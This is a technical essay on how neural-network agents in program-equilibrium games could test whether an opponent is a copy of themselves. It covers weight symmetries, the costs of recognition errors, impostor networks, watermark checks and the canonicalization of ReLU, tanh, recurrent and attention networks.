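Every neuron in the example is necessary, because with one neuron in each hidden layer the output could depend only on a single weighted sum of x and y, which is not true of this function. Removing spare neurons therefore does not remove all hidden symmetries from ReLU networks, although it does for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Grillo and Montúfar prove that the example is not an isolated case. They construct an open region of weight vectors in which no neuron can be removed and a continuous hidden symmetry remains.

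Because the three patterns involve only signs, Gegenfurtner and colleagues could bound how often they occur. For weight vectors drawn evenly from a ball around zero, with n₁ and n₂ neurons in the two hidden layers, the identifiable share is at least

1 − n₂·2^(−n₁) − n₁·2^(−n₁n₂)

and at most (1 − 2^(−(n₁+1)))^n₂. With five neurons in each layer, the share lies between 84% and 92%. With ten in each, it is above 99%. In this class, then, a test that knows only permutation and rescaling would seldom meet a hidden symmetry once the layers have ten neurons or more, unless training favours one of the sign patterns or an opponent chooses it on purpose.

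Checking two consecutive layers at a time is not enough to establish that a deeper network is identifiable. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show this with a network of three hidden layers. The first two layers together are identifiable, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* derives a complete set of symmetries for ReLU networks using a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. Some of these symmetries span many layers and change large parts of the network at once.

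## What comparing raw weights gets wrong, and what each error costs

Reordering and rescaling are enough to make a copy test that compares raw weights fail, even without hidden symmetries, which are hard to list. A false refusal (rate β) occurs when the test rejects a network that computes the same function, and a false acceptance (rate α) occurs when it accepts one that computes a different function. An impostor is a network that passes the test, or tries to, and then defects.

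The calculations on small networks and the payoff formulas below are worked out here, except where the text names a source.

### Close weights, different functions

CliqueBot requires exact equality, which is impractical for networks because even saving a network at lower precision changes its weights slightly. The obvious way to relax this requirement is to accept any opponent whose weight vector is close enough. Two common measures of closeness are the distance between the vectors (the square root of the sum of the squared differences) and their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

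Networks A and B compute the same function, but their weight vectors, (3, 4, 2, −1, 0, 5) and (−0.5, 0, 10, 6, 8, 1), are far apart. The squared differences add up to 221.25, which gives a Euclidean distance of 14.9, and the cosine similarity is only 0.17.

An impostor can be much closer. Exchanging A's two output weights gives the network A′, with weight vector

(3, 4, 5, −1, 0, 2),

which computes 5·relu(3x + 4) + 2·relu(−x). Only two entries have changed, by 3 each, so A′ lies √18, or about 4.2, from A.

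For example, each player in a game could be a short program containing one of the networks. The program applies the copy test to the opponent's weights and defects if the opponent fails. If the opponent passes, the program feeds its own network a number x that describes the situation, and cooperates if the output is above 9.

| Network | Output at x = 0 | Action | Output at x = −2 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
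| A | 8 | Defect | 10 | Cooperate |
| B | 8 | Defect | 10 | Cooperate |
| A′ | 20 | Cooperate | 4 | Defect |

A′ does the opposite of A at both inputs. If A's test accepts A′ at x = −2, A cooperates and A′ defects, so A′ gets 4 points and A gets 0. If A and B reject each other at the same input, both defect, and each gets 1 point instead of 3.

No tolerance avoids both mistakes. The next table adds two networks that compute A's function. One is A with its neurons swapped. The other is A with the first neuron's input weight and bias multiplied by 100 and its output weight divided by 100.

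| Network | Same function as A? | Distance from A | Cosine similarity to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | No | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| A with neurons swapped | Yes | 9.1 | 0.25 |
| B | Yes | 14.9 | 0.17 |
| A with one neuron rescaled by 100 | Yes | 495 | 0.68 |

Any tolerance wide enough to accept B also accepts A′, and excluding A′ means excluding all three equivalents. Cosine similarity also fails, because A′ has the highest score in the table.

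Two equivalent networks can be arbitrarily far apart in raw weights, because the rescaling factor has no upper limit. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues make this point for ReLU networks in general in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (2024). They also mention the natural remedy of taking the smallest distance over all rescalings of both networks, but note that this minimum may be hard to compute.

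### Tests that discard too much

A designer might try to stop refusing reordered networks by sorting the weights before comparing them. Suppose the test puts the incoming weights and biases of all neurons in one sorted list, and the output weights in another. For network A the lists are

(−1, 0), (3, 4) and 2, 5.

The swapped version of A gives the same lists, so the test correctly accepts it. But A′ also gives the same lists, so the test wrongly accepts it too. A′ differs from A only in which output weight belongs to which neuron, and sorting the lists separately discards that information.

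The same two lists of incoming and outgoing weights can produce more functions as the layer gets wider. With 32 neurons, the lists can be paired in 32! ways, and for generic weights each pairing gives a different function.

Summary statistics such as averages lose information in a similar way. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, tested them on recurrent networks with 32 hidden neurons and 1,218 weights, each built to play a known strategy in a repeated game. Two of the strategies were grim, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then defects forever, and tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. If an opponent defects once and then cooperates, only tit-for-tat goes back to cooperating.

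Crayton reduced each network to 22 numbers: its width, its count of active neurons, and four statistics for each of its five arrays of weights. This fingerprint could not separate grim from tit-for-tat, or either of them from a control network with shuffled weights.

Comparing the number of active neurons can also cause false refusals. Crayton's compiler gives a strategy with n internal states 2n + 1 active neurons, so grim and tit-for-tat, which have two states each, both get five. These counts changed when Crayton permuted, rescaled and padded the networks, even though the networks' functions stayed the same.

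### What a tolerance means at different scales

Rescaling also causes false acceptances. A neuron with input weight 1, bias 0 and output weight 1 computes relu(x). So does a neuron with input weight 0.001, bias 0 and output weight 1000, since 1000·relu(0.001x) = relu(x). Changing the second neuron's input weight by only 0.002, from 0.001 to −0.001, makes it compute relu(−x), which is zero when x is positive and positive when x is negative.

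| Weights for relu(x) | Weights for relu(−x) | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| (0.001, 0, 1000) | (−0.001, 0, 1000) | 0.002 |

A test with a tolerance of 0.01 rejects the flipped neuron in the first row and accepts it in the second, although both rows compare the same two functions. If the agent cooperates when the output is positive, the flipped network defects at every positive x, exactly where the original cooperates.

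A distance tolerance does limit how much two functions can differ, provided that the weights also have a maximum size. Gonon and colleagues quote a bound of this kind for ReLU networks without biases. Let L be the number of weight matrices, W the largest width and R a cap on the norm of each matrix, which measures how much the matrix can enlarge its input. If no two corresponding weights differ by more than d, the outputs for an input x differ by at most

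(W‖x‖ + 1) · W · L² · R^(L−1) · d,

where ‖x‖ is the largest entry of x, ignoring signs. For the neuron above, L = 2 and W = 1. The first row of the table has R = 1 and d = 2, and the second has R = 1,000 and d = 0.002. Both give 8(|x| + 1), so the larger cap exactly cancels the smaller distance.

The guarantee is also weak for deep networks. With ten weight matrices, a width of 100, R = 2 and inputs between −1 and 1, the factor in front of d is about 5 × 10⁸. To guarantee outputs within 0.1 of each other, the weights would have to agree to within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is finer than the usual 32-bit number format can represent for weights near 1. This is a worst-case bound. Most pairs of networks with such small differences in weights would have outputs much closer than it guarantees, but an opponent trying to exploit the test can look for the worst case.

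*How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation* (2019) treats unbalanced weights like 0.001 and 1000 as one of several pathologies in the relation between weights and functions, and notes that rescaling can always balance them. Here, balancing turns (0.001, 0, 1000) into (1, 0, 1), and the flip again moves the weights by 2. Balancing doesn't change the order of the neurons, so the swapped version of A would still be farther from A than many networks with different functions.

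Gonon and colleagues avoid the dependence on scale by multiplying the weights along each route from an input or a bias to the output, then comparing these products. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the products, because the factor cancels. Network A has the products (6, 8, −5, 0) and A′ has (15, 20, −2, 0), so the absolute differences add up to 24. Gonon and colleagues prove that the two outputs can then differ by at most 24|x|, or 24 if |x| is below 1. At x = 0 the actual difference is 12.

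The theorem needs no cap on the weights, but it applies only if no two corresponding weights have opposite signs, and the flipped neuron fails that condition. The products also depend on the order of the neurons. B's products are (−5, 0, 6, 8), and its total difference from A is 38, which is larger than that of A′.

### How an agent refers to itself

To test whether an opponent is a copy of itself, an agent needs some access to its own weights. It can carry a fixed reference to them, as Howard's BASIC program carries a quotation of its own text, or receive them as input each time it runs. The choice affects what happens when the agent meets a permuted copy.

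Suppose a network with weight vector θ uses θ as a fixed reference, cooperating exactly when its input is θ. A permuted copy still uses θ as its reference, because switching to the copy's own weights would change the function.

The original therefore exploits the copy, 4 points to 0, as in the lopsided meeting described in the background section. Two copies with different permutations defect against each other, because neither reads θ. A permuted copy even defects against an exact duplicate of itself. An owner who reorders such a network's neurons therefore loses the cooperation of every opponent except those built to cooperate with the new ordering.

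In the other design, a fixed comparison rule receives both weight vectors and cooperates if they are equal. Tennenholtz's original paper allows for this by including the expression MY PROGRAM in its programming language, which refers to the file of whichever player uses it. In *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) write the rule as a function of the player's own program text and the opponent's. The original network and a permuted copy then both defect, as with the external comparison program described earlier.

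Both designs work again if the agent tests for any member of a weight vector's orbit, the set of all its permuted and positively rescaled versions, instead of for that one vector.

With a fixed reference, the network now cooperates when it receives any member of θ's orbit. Every permuted or rescaled copy of the network computes the same function and has weights in that orbit, so all the copies cooperate with one another. When the agent instead receives its own weights at run time, it cooperates if its weights and the other player's are in the same orbit. If symmetry s turns θ into one player's weights and symmetry t turns θ into the other's, then undoing s and applying t turns the first player's weights into the second's, so both are in the same orbit. This works because permutations and positive rescalings can be reversed and applied one after another.

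The table gives the points for each meeting, at G = 3. "Permuted" means any reordering that actually changes the weight vector.

| Meeting | Fixed reference | Own weights at run time | Orbit test, either design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and exact duplicate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Original and permuted copy | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Two copies with different permutations | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
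| Permuted copy and its exact duplicate | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

The orbit test also excludes A′. Symmetries preserve the function, and A and A′ have different outputs at x = 0, so no symmetry connects them. The test cannot recognize equivalent networks in different orbits, such as the two versions of the tent function. Van der Hoek and colleagues also state the ideal rule, which is to cooperate if the two texts have the same meaning, but they dismiss it as unrealistic for programs in general.

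### A watermark that depends on neuron numbers

Owners of published models face a related problem when they want to show that someone else's network derives from theirs. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) presents a hidden mark, or watermark, for this purpose in spiking neural networks. Neurons in these networks accumulate input over time and emit a pulse when the total passes a threshold.

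The owner trains the network so that a secret input drives certain neurons above or below their thresholds at certain time steps. Each state stores one bit. The owner's key identifies the states by layer, neuron number and time step, so the check depends on particular positions, much as a raw comparison of weights does.

Riaño and colleagues permuted all 128 hidden units in a small recurrent network and made the compensating change in the next layer. The network's output scores moved by at most 0.0000029, but the share of wrong bits rose from 0 to 0.438, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When they duplicated every unit and divided its outgoing weights between the two copies before permuting, the share rose to 0.562, again with almost no effect on the output.

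Another test used SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with 215 million parameters. Each of 20 copies of the model had a different 64-bit key embedded in it, and a pass required at least 51 matching bits.

| Change to the model | Average matching bits | Keys that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 20 of 20 |
| Removal of 90% of the weights | 59.4 | 20 of 20 |
| Permutation of the channels | 32.6 | 0 of 20 |
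| Permutation, then realignment with the protected original | 59.4 | 20 of 20 |

Removing 90% of the weights raised the model's validation loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 5 to 46. The check therefore accepted a model with badly damaged behavior and rejected one that behaved as before. An owner tracing stolen models would want the damaged model accepted, since it derives from the original. For a game-playing agent using the same check to test for copies, both results would be errors.

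The permutation had moved the watermark without removing it. Riaño and colleagues found it again by pairing the network's channels with channels in the protected original that responded similarly to ordinary inputs, so their method requires access to the original.

The list of symmetries must also fit the architecture. In their experiments, rescaling a layer of a spiking network without adjusting its thresholds changed the output scores by as much as 5.1. The function stayed the same only when the thresholds were scaled in proportion.

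### The price of each error

The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma put a price on α and β. Take the one-parameter payoffs from the background section, where mutual cooperation gives each player G and a lone defector gets G + 1. Suppose two copies meet and each mistakenly refuses the other with probability β, independently. A copy's expected payoff is then

G(1 − β)² + (G + 1)β(1 − β) + β² = G − (G − 1)β.

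The three terms on the left stand for mutual cooperation, defecting alone and mutual defection. Cooperating alone adds nothing.

An impostor that always defects gets 1 if the copy refuses it and G + 1 if the copy accepts it. Its expected payoff is 1 + Gα. A player gains nothing by switching to this impostor only if 1 + Gα is at most G − (G − 1)β, or equivalently

Gα + (G − 1)β ≤ G − 1.

The independence assumption makes the calculation easy to follow but does not affect the result. Each player's action changes both scores by a fixed amount, so the result depends only on the two separate error rates.

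At G = 3 the condition is 3α + 2β ≤ 2.

| α | β | Copy's payoff | Impostor's payoff | Condition holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes, with equality |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | No |

Without false refusals, cooperation survives this deviation as long as α is at most 2/3. An extra percentage point of α reduces the margin 1.5 times as much as an extra point of β. This ratio is G/(G − 1), so it is close to 1 when cooperation is very valuable and large when G is barely above 1.

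If every player uses the copy test, there are no impostors, so false refusals are the only errors that lower anyone's payoff. The rate α still matters because it determines whether players would gain by switching to another strategy.

Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, derived the same inequality for G = 5. In their model, each player receives a noisy signal about whether the opponent follows the same code of conduct. The signal is "different" with probability p between copies and with probability q for a player facing a deviator. Copies earn 5 − 4p and a constant defector earns 6 − 5q, so cooperation is an equilibrium if q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5. Substituting β for p and 1 − α for q gives 5α + 4β ≤ 4.

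Recognition errors do much less harm when the game is repeated. Block and Levine consider players who use the grim strategy after the signal "same" and always defect after "different". If copies never misread each other and the game lasts ten rounds, players need only a 1/42 chance of detecting a deviator to sustain cooperation. Cooperation could therefore survive an α of nearly 98% in the copy test, compared with a limit of 80% in the one-shot game with the same payoffs.

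### Evolving populations and smaller deviations

The inequality assumes that a single player deviates while everyone else uses the copy test. In a mixed population, copies also meet impostors, and in each such meeting a copy scores α points less on average than if it always refused. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 1999) studies populations in which players usually adopt the most successful strategy around them and very rarely invent a new one. In these populations, a strategy wins in the long run if it outscores each rival in every mixture of the two where it makes up at least half the population.

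Applied to the payoffs above, their criterion becomes

(G + 1)α + (G − 1)β < G − 1.

This is stricter than the equilibrium condition. With G = 3, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, 3α + 2β is 1.7, which satisfies the equilibrium condition, but 4α + 2β is 2.2, which is above 2. In a population that is half copies and half impostors, the copies then average 1.65 points and the impostors 1.75.

Levine and Pesendorfer also found false refusals in their own model. Players can follow the same plan yet fail to recognize one another because their strategies differ in what Levine and Pesendorfer call extraneous detail. The population usually settles on one version of the strategy but occasionally moves to another. During the transition, players with different versions punish each other, as owners of differently ordered copies of a network would.

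Impostors that don't always defect are also a concern. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives an example where each player submits a threshold and cooperates if a measured difference is at most that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate.

Suppose one player lowers the threshold by a small δ. The gap grows by δ while the limit falls by δ, so this player now defects with probability 2δ. The opponent's limit has not changed, so the opponent defects with probability δ. The player who deviated earns

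2δ + G(1 − δ) = G + (2 − G)δ,

which exceeds G whenever G is below 2. At G = 1.5 and δ = 0.25, for instance, the deviation earns 1.625 instead of 1.5. A player who always defects would earn only 1, because the opponent would always notice. The test therefore passes the α and β inequality at G = 1.5 and still fails to support cooperation. This agrees with the result in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, whose proof that such cooperative equilibria exist assumes that G is at least 2.

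More generally, an impostor gains one point for each additional defection and loses G points for each additional refusal. To deter it from defecting slightly more often, the test must raise its probability of refusal by at least 1/G of the increase in its probability of defection. In the example, refusal rises half as fast as defection, which is enough only if G is at least 2.

### Impostors built to pass

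In these formulas, α is the acceptance rate of the program the deviator submits. An equilibrium requires that no available program do better, so the relevant α is the highest acceptance rate any impostor could achieve. The average rate for randomly chosen networks can be far too low.

The watermark experiments show the difference between random keys and keys chosen after inspecting the network. Riaño and colleagues tried 30,000 random keys on their SpikeGPT models, and none passed. But on a small network without a watermark, a claimant who inspected the network before choosing a key could match all 32 bits, when 22 were enough to pass, both in the hidden states and in a second check on the output. They propose that owners publish a timestamped commitment to the key before releasing the model. A player in the program game has no equivalent protection, because an equilibrium must withstand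 an opponent who chooses the best possible reply to the copy test.

Levine and Pesendorfer reach a similar result. When they add a strategy that can pass for any other, cooperation disappears in the long run. The inequality explains this, because with α = 1 an impostor that always defects earns G + 1, which is more than a copy can earn even without false refusals.

A deterministic copy test accepts a given network either always or never, so a single impostor that passes raises α to 1. Tests that sort weights separately and tests with a loose distance tolerance both have this weakness. An opponent can create an impostor without any search, just by exchanging two output weights or flipping the sign of a small weight.

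For false refusals, an average β is meaningful, because two players who want to cooperate do not try to fail each other's tests, and the order of a network's neurons is usually an accident of training or storage. If two players store the same network with its 32 hidden neurons in independent random orders, the raw vectors match with probability 1/32!. An exact comparison then has an α of 0 and a β of almost exactly 1. It satisfies the equilibrium condition, but the players nearly always defect and earn about 1 point each.

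A test that compares whole orbits keeps α at exactly 0, because every network it accepts computes the same function. It wrongly rejects an equivalent network only when none of the listed symmetries map one network to the other. An agent applying this test must decide whether two weight vectors share an orbit without searching through all 32! orderings and infinitely many rescalings.

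## Converting both networks to a standard form before comparing them

An agent can avoid that search by rewriting both weight vectors according to fixed rules. If the rules turn every member of an orbit into the same vector, the agent only has to check whether the two results are equal. The resulting vector is the orbit's standard form, or canonical form, and finding it is called canonicalization.

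### The procedure for ReLU networks

The agent runs the same steps on its own network and on the opponent's, beginning with the first hidden layer.

1. Delete every neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, and every neuron that is visibly dead. In the first layer, this means a neuron with no nonzero incoming weights and no positive bias. In later layers, it means a neuron with no positive incoming weights and no positive bias. If a neuron's incoming weights are all zero but its bias is positive, its output is constant, so add its contribution to the next layer's biases and delete it too.
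2. Divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by their joint length (the square root of the sum of their squares), and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number.
3. Merge neurons that now have identical incoming weights and biases by adding their outgoing weights. Delete the merged neuron if these sums are all zero.
4. Sort the neurons by bias, smallest first.
5. Put the next layer's incoming weights in the same order, then repeat steps 1 to 4 on that layer.
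6. After the last hidden layer, start again if a deletion has left an earlier neuron with no outgoing weights. Otherwise, compare the two results.

In network A, the first neuron has input weight 3 and bias 4, which form a vector of length 5. Scaling divides both by 5 and multiplies the output weight by 5, so (3, 4, 2) becomes (0.6, 0.8, 10). The second neuron, (−1, 0, 5), already has an input vector of length 1, and it goes first because its bias is smaller.

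| Network | Lengths | Standard form |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 1 | (−1, 0, 5), (0.6, 0.8, 10) |
| B | 0.5 and 10 | (−1, 0, 5), (0.6, 0.8, 10) |
| A′ | 5 and 1 | (−1, 0, 2), (0.6, 0.8, 25) |

After conversion, A and B match exactly, although their raw weights were 14.9 apart. A′, which computes a different function because its output weights were exchanged, was only 4.2 from A before conversion and is 15.3 away after it. The padded and split versions of A also convert to A's standard form, because the first step deletes the padding and the third merges the split neuron back into one.

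Scaling must come before merging, because neurons whose weights differ only in scale, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8), become identical only after scaling. The layers must also be processed from input to output, because scaling one layer changes the incoming weights of the next. Suppose A's two neurons feed a second-layer neuron with weights 2 and 5 and bias −3, while B's feed one with weights 10 and 1 and the same bias. Counting the bias, these weight vectors have lengths of about 6.2 and 10.5, so scaling the second layer first would apply different factors to equivalent neurons. Once the first layer is in standard form, both second-layer neurons have weights 5 and 10 and bias −3.

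*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) divides by the length of the incoming weights, excluding the bias. The scaled bias is then the signed distance from the origin to the boundary where the neuron switches on, and A's first neuron becomes (1, 4/3, 6). Both conventions put the neurons in the same order, but including the bias in the length keeps every scaled bias between −1 and 1.

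Kutomanov leaves the output layer unscaled, since no later layer could compensate for the change. For classifiers, *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) normalizes the last layer's weights as well. A copy test should omit that step, because it changes the output scores and could make two different functions look the same.

The two players do not have to agree on a standard form, whereas CliqueBots have to share an encoding. Each agent converts both networks itself, and the result of the comparison depends only on whether the networks share an orbit. An agent that sorts from smallest to largest therefore gets the same result as one that sorts from largest to smallest.

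### Signs in tanh networks

Tanh neurons have no free scale factor, so the agent skips the scaling step and fixes their signs instead. One convention is to make every bias positive, flipping the signs of the neuron's weights where necessary, and then sort the neurons by bias. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, attributes this method to Rüger and Ossen (1997) and notes that it can fail when the network has redundant neurons. The method also doesn't determine the sign when a bias is zero, so it can leave (2, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, −1) in different forms even though they are the same neuron.

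Farrugia-Roberts's own algorithm, for one hidden layer, first removes all redundancy. It applies four rules until none of them fits:

- If a neuron's output weight is zero, clear the neuron.
- If its input weight is zero, add its constant output to the output bias and clear it.
- If two neurons have the same input weight and bias, add their output weights and clear one of them.
- If two neurons have opposite input weights and biases, subtract one output weight from the other and clear one of them.

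The algorithm then flips the remaining neurons so that their input weights are positive and sorts them by decreasing input weight and then by decreasing bias. With several inputs, it makes each neuron's first nonzero input weight positive.

For example, take a network with no output bias and four neurons:

(−2, 1, 3), (2, −1, 4), (0, 0.5, 2), (−1, 3, 1).

The first two neurons are opposites, so they combine into (2, −1, 1). The third always contributes 2·tanh(0.5), or about 0.924, which moves to the output bias. The fourth flips to (1, −3, −1). The standard form therefore has the neurons (2, −1, 1) and (1, −3, −1), then two cleared neurons that keep the vector at its original length, and an output bias of 0.924. An agent comparing networks of different widths would drop the cleared neurons.

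Farrugia-Roberts proved that the algorithm preserves the network's function and that it returns the same output for any two weight vectors that implement the same function. The proof of the second claim uses Sussmann's theorem about tanh networks without redundant neurons.

### Recurrent networks and attention

In a recurrent network, the agent must reorder the rows and columns of the recurrent matrix in the same way. Scaling is harder because multiplying one ReLU neuron by a factor changes the recurrent weights that other neurons receive from it, which changes the lengths of their incoming weight vectors. The agent can avoid this problem by computing each neuron's length from only its external input weights and bias, which other neurons' factors do not affect. It can use the same values to fix the signs of tanh neurons. Neurons with neither external input nor bias need a separate rule.

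Duplicates are harder to spot as well. For example, suppose two neurons have the same external weights and bias, and each also receives half of its own previous value. Their recurrent rows, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), differ, but if both neurons start at zero, their values are equal at every step. To find such duplicates, the agent can group neurons with equal external weights, biases and starting values, then repeatedly split any group whose members receive different total weights from some group. When no more groups split, the neurons in each group always have the same value, so the agent can merge them.

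For attention, a standard form has to remove the change of basis for queries and keys that Zhao and colleagues describe. The simplest way is to store the product W_Q W_Kᵀ instead of the two matrices, since a change of basis does not change the product. In GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 coordinates, the product has 589,824 entries per head, while the two matrices have 98,304 in total, ignoring biases.

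A more compact choice uses the singular value decomposition, which writes the product as UΣVᵀ. U and V each have perpendicular columns of length 1, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative numbers called singular values. U√Σ and V√Σ can then serve as the standard query and key matrices. If the nonzero singular values are all different, they determine the order of the columns, and only a sign convention is still needed. If two are equal, applying the same rotation to the corresponding columns of U and V leaves the product unchanged, so the decomposition does not select a single basis.

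The agent must treat the value and output matrices the same way, then sort the heads. In models that rotate queries and keys by position, the single product of the query and key matrices no longer determines the scores, so the agent must handle each pair of rotated coordinates separately.

### Near-ties

The worked run used exact numbers, but computers round. Multiplying a stored weight by 3 often introduces a rounding error, though multiplying by 2 usually doesn't, so even a copy that was only rescaled may compute a slightly different function. The square roots in the scaling step add more rounding errors. An agent can avoid those by dividing by the sum of the absolute values instead and working in fractions, which turns A's first neuron into (3/7, 4/7, 14). This doesn't undo rounding that happened before the agent received the weights, so in practice the comparison needs a small tolerance.

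Comparing weights within a tolerance is safer after scaling, because scaling balances weights like 0.001 and 1000. In the raw weights, flipping the sign of the 0.001 would change it so little that the comparison could miss it.

Sorting introduces a new weakness, though. Take the network

relu(0.866x + 0.500) + 3·relu(−0.865x + 0.501).

Both neurons have length 1, up to rounding, and the first has the smaller bias. Now add noise of 0.002 to that bias. It rises to 0.502, and scaling brings it back to about 0.5015, which is still above 0.501. The neurons trade places:

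| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.866, 0.500, 1) | (−0.865, 0.501, 3) |
| With noise | (−0.865, 0.501, 3) | (0.865, 0.5015, 1.001) |

The output never changes by more than 0.002, but the standard forms are about 3.74 apart, roughly 1,900 times the size of the noise. A copy test with any sensible tolerance would fail to identify this network as a copy. Swapping the two neurons in one of the lists reduces the distance to about 0.002, which makes this failure easy to recognize.

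Near-ties become more common as layers get wider. If 32 biases fall at random in an interval of length 2, the closest two are on average about 0.002 apart, so the noise in the example is already large enough to swap their order. With 1,000 biases, the smallest gap averages about two millionths. Kutomanov makes the same objection to sorting by how often neurons are active on sample data and to sorting by incoming weights, where a tiny change in the first weight can also alter the order.

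The canonicalization procedure in *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* uses alignment instead of sorting. It reorders the neurons of every network to make it resemble one reference network as closely as possible, using all of a neuron's weights instead of a single bias. The available alignment methods are only approximate, so the procedure removes differences of scale exactly but differences of order only approximately, and two reordered copies of the same network can still end up with different forms.

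### Exact ties

If two neurons have the same bias, sorting by bias leaves their order undefined. Such ties almost never happen with full-precision weights, but they are common in quantized networks, which store each number as one of a limited set of values to save memory.

Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, checked 60,000 small networks for ties, meaning equal biases within a hidden layer. Each network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and was trained to reproduce one image of a handwritten digit. They rounded the biases in each layer to evenly spaced values between the layer's smallest and largest bias, then counted the networks without ties in either hidden layer.

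| Precision of the biases | Networks without ties |
|---|---|
| Full | 100% |
| 16 bits | 97.98% |
| 12 bits | 72.66% |
| 8 bits | 0.62% |

The steep fall is an instance of the birthday problem. Each layer has 496 pairs of neurons, and any pair can tie. If the biases were evenly spread, about 78% of networks would have no ties at 12 bits and about 2% at 8 bits. The 8-bit networks still reproduced their images reasonably well, so ties can occur in networks that work.

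Some architectures, including many transformers, have no biases to sort by. For these, Dayan and colleagues suggest sorting by a norm of the incoming weights, such as the sum of their absolute values or the square root of the sum of their squares. At 8 bits, about 80% of their networks had no ties in at least one of six orderings, one by bias and five by different norms. At 6 bits and below, many networks had ties in all six. In a copy test for ReLU networks, the norm used for sorting must differ from the one used for scaling. If the scaling step gives every neuron's incoming weights length 1, sorting by that length makes all the neurons tie.

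The procedure above breaks ties more reliably by using lexicographic order, as in a dictionary. When two neurons have equal biases, the agent compares their first incoming weights, then their second, and so on until it finds a difference. There must be one, because after merging, no two neurons in a layer share both their bias and all their incoming weights. The network's inputs have a fixed order, so the agent can sort the first hidden layer this way, then use the order of each sorted layer to compare incoming weights in the next.

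### Graph isomorphism without merging

A designer might leave out the merging step, for example so that the test accepts only networks of the same width. Resolving ties can then be as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two sets of points joined by lines are the same apart from the names of the points. The best general method, published by László Babai in 2015, takes somewhat more than polynomial time in the worst case.

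The reduction turns any graph into a ReLU network with two hidden layers:

1. For each point of the graph, create a first-layer neuron that computes relu(x).
2. For each line, create a second-layer neuron with bias 0. Give it weight 1 from the two points that the line joins and weight 0 from all the others.
3. Give every second-layer neuron output weight 1.

The first and second layers form a bipartite graph. The first-layer neurons all tie, and so do the second-layer biases. Only the second weight matrix, which has one row per line and one column per point, contains information about the graph.

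Reordering the hidden neurons reorders these rows and columns. If two graphs are the same apart from names, renaming the points and lines turns one matrix into the other, so the two networks are in the same orbit. Conversely, a reordering that turns one matrix into the other also matches the points and lines of the graphs. Rescaling can't produce any other matches, because it would change some of the 1s. A fast method for putting such networks into a standard form without merging would therefore also solve graph isomorphism quickly.

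This hardness applies to deciding whether two networks lie in the same orbit, and networks in different orbits can still compute the same function. For example, a hexagon has six points and six lines, as does a pair of separate triangles, so the networks built from them have the same shape. Their second weight matrices have ranks 5 and 6, respectively, and reordering rows and columns cannot change a matrix's rank, so the networks lie in different orbits. But in both networks, each second-layer neuron receives relu(x) from two points and outputs 2·relu(x). Each network has six such neurons, so both compute 12·relu(x).

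Merging the identical neurons in the first layer, then those in the second, solves the problem by reducing both networks to 12·relu(relu(x)). Without merging, a test would do a lot of unnecessary work and then reject an equivalent network. Dayan and colleagues use a similar pair of tied networks, also with different ranks, as an example where common invariant readers give the same output for both networks. Their theory implies that if all such readers give the same output for two networks, those networks compute the same function.

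### Where sorting is continuous

A standard form is continuous if small changes to the weights produce only small changes to the form. Dayan and colleagues prove that sorting neurons by bias has this property for networks in general position, where no two neurons in a hidden layer have equal biases.

The construction gives each neuron a rank, which is the number of neurons in its layer with a smaller bias. It labels every weight with the ranks of the two neurons it connects, then arranges all the weights and biases by layer and rank. Reordering the original neurons moves the labels along with the weights, so the arranged list stays the same. The list is also in the original orbit, since the construction only permutes neurons.

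If the smallest gap between two biases in a layer is g, changing each bias by less than g/2 cannot alter their ranks. The procedure therefore applies the same permutation to every network within that range. Because a fixed permutation preserves distances, the procedure is continuous there.

The range shrinks to zero as g approaches zero, so continuity in general position does not solve the near-tie problem. A network with biases 0.500 and 0.501 is in general position, but its order is guaranteed to stay the same only if each bias changes by less than 0.0005.

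Dayan and colleagues consider only permutations. When the agent also scales the neurons, the scaled biases must be in general position. For example, neurons with weights (3, 4) and (−6, 8) have different raw biases, 4 and 8, but the same scaled bias, 0.8.

### Why no rule is continuous everywhere

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* that no rule for ordering two or more items, each consisting of two or more numbers, can prevent the standard form from jumping as those numbers change gradually. This applies to neurons, since even the simplest has an input weight, a bias and an output weight.

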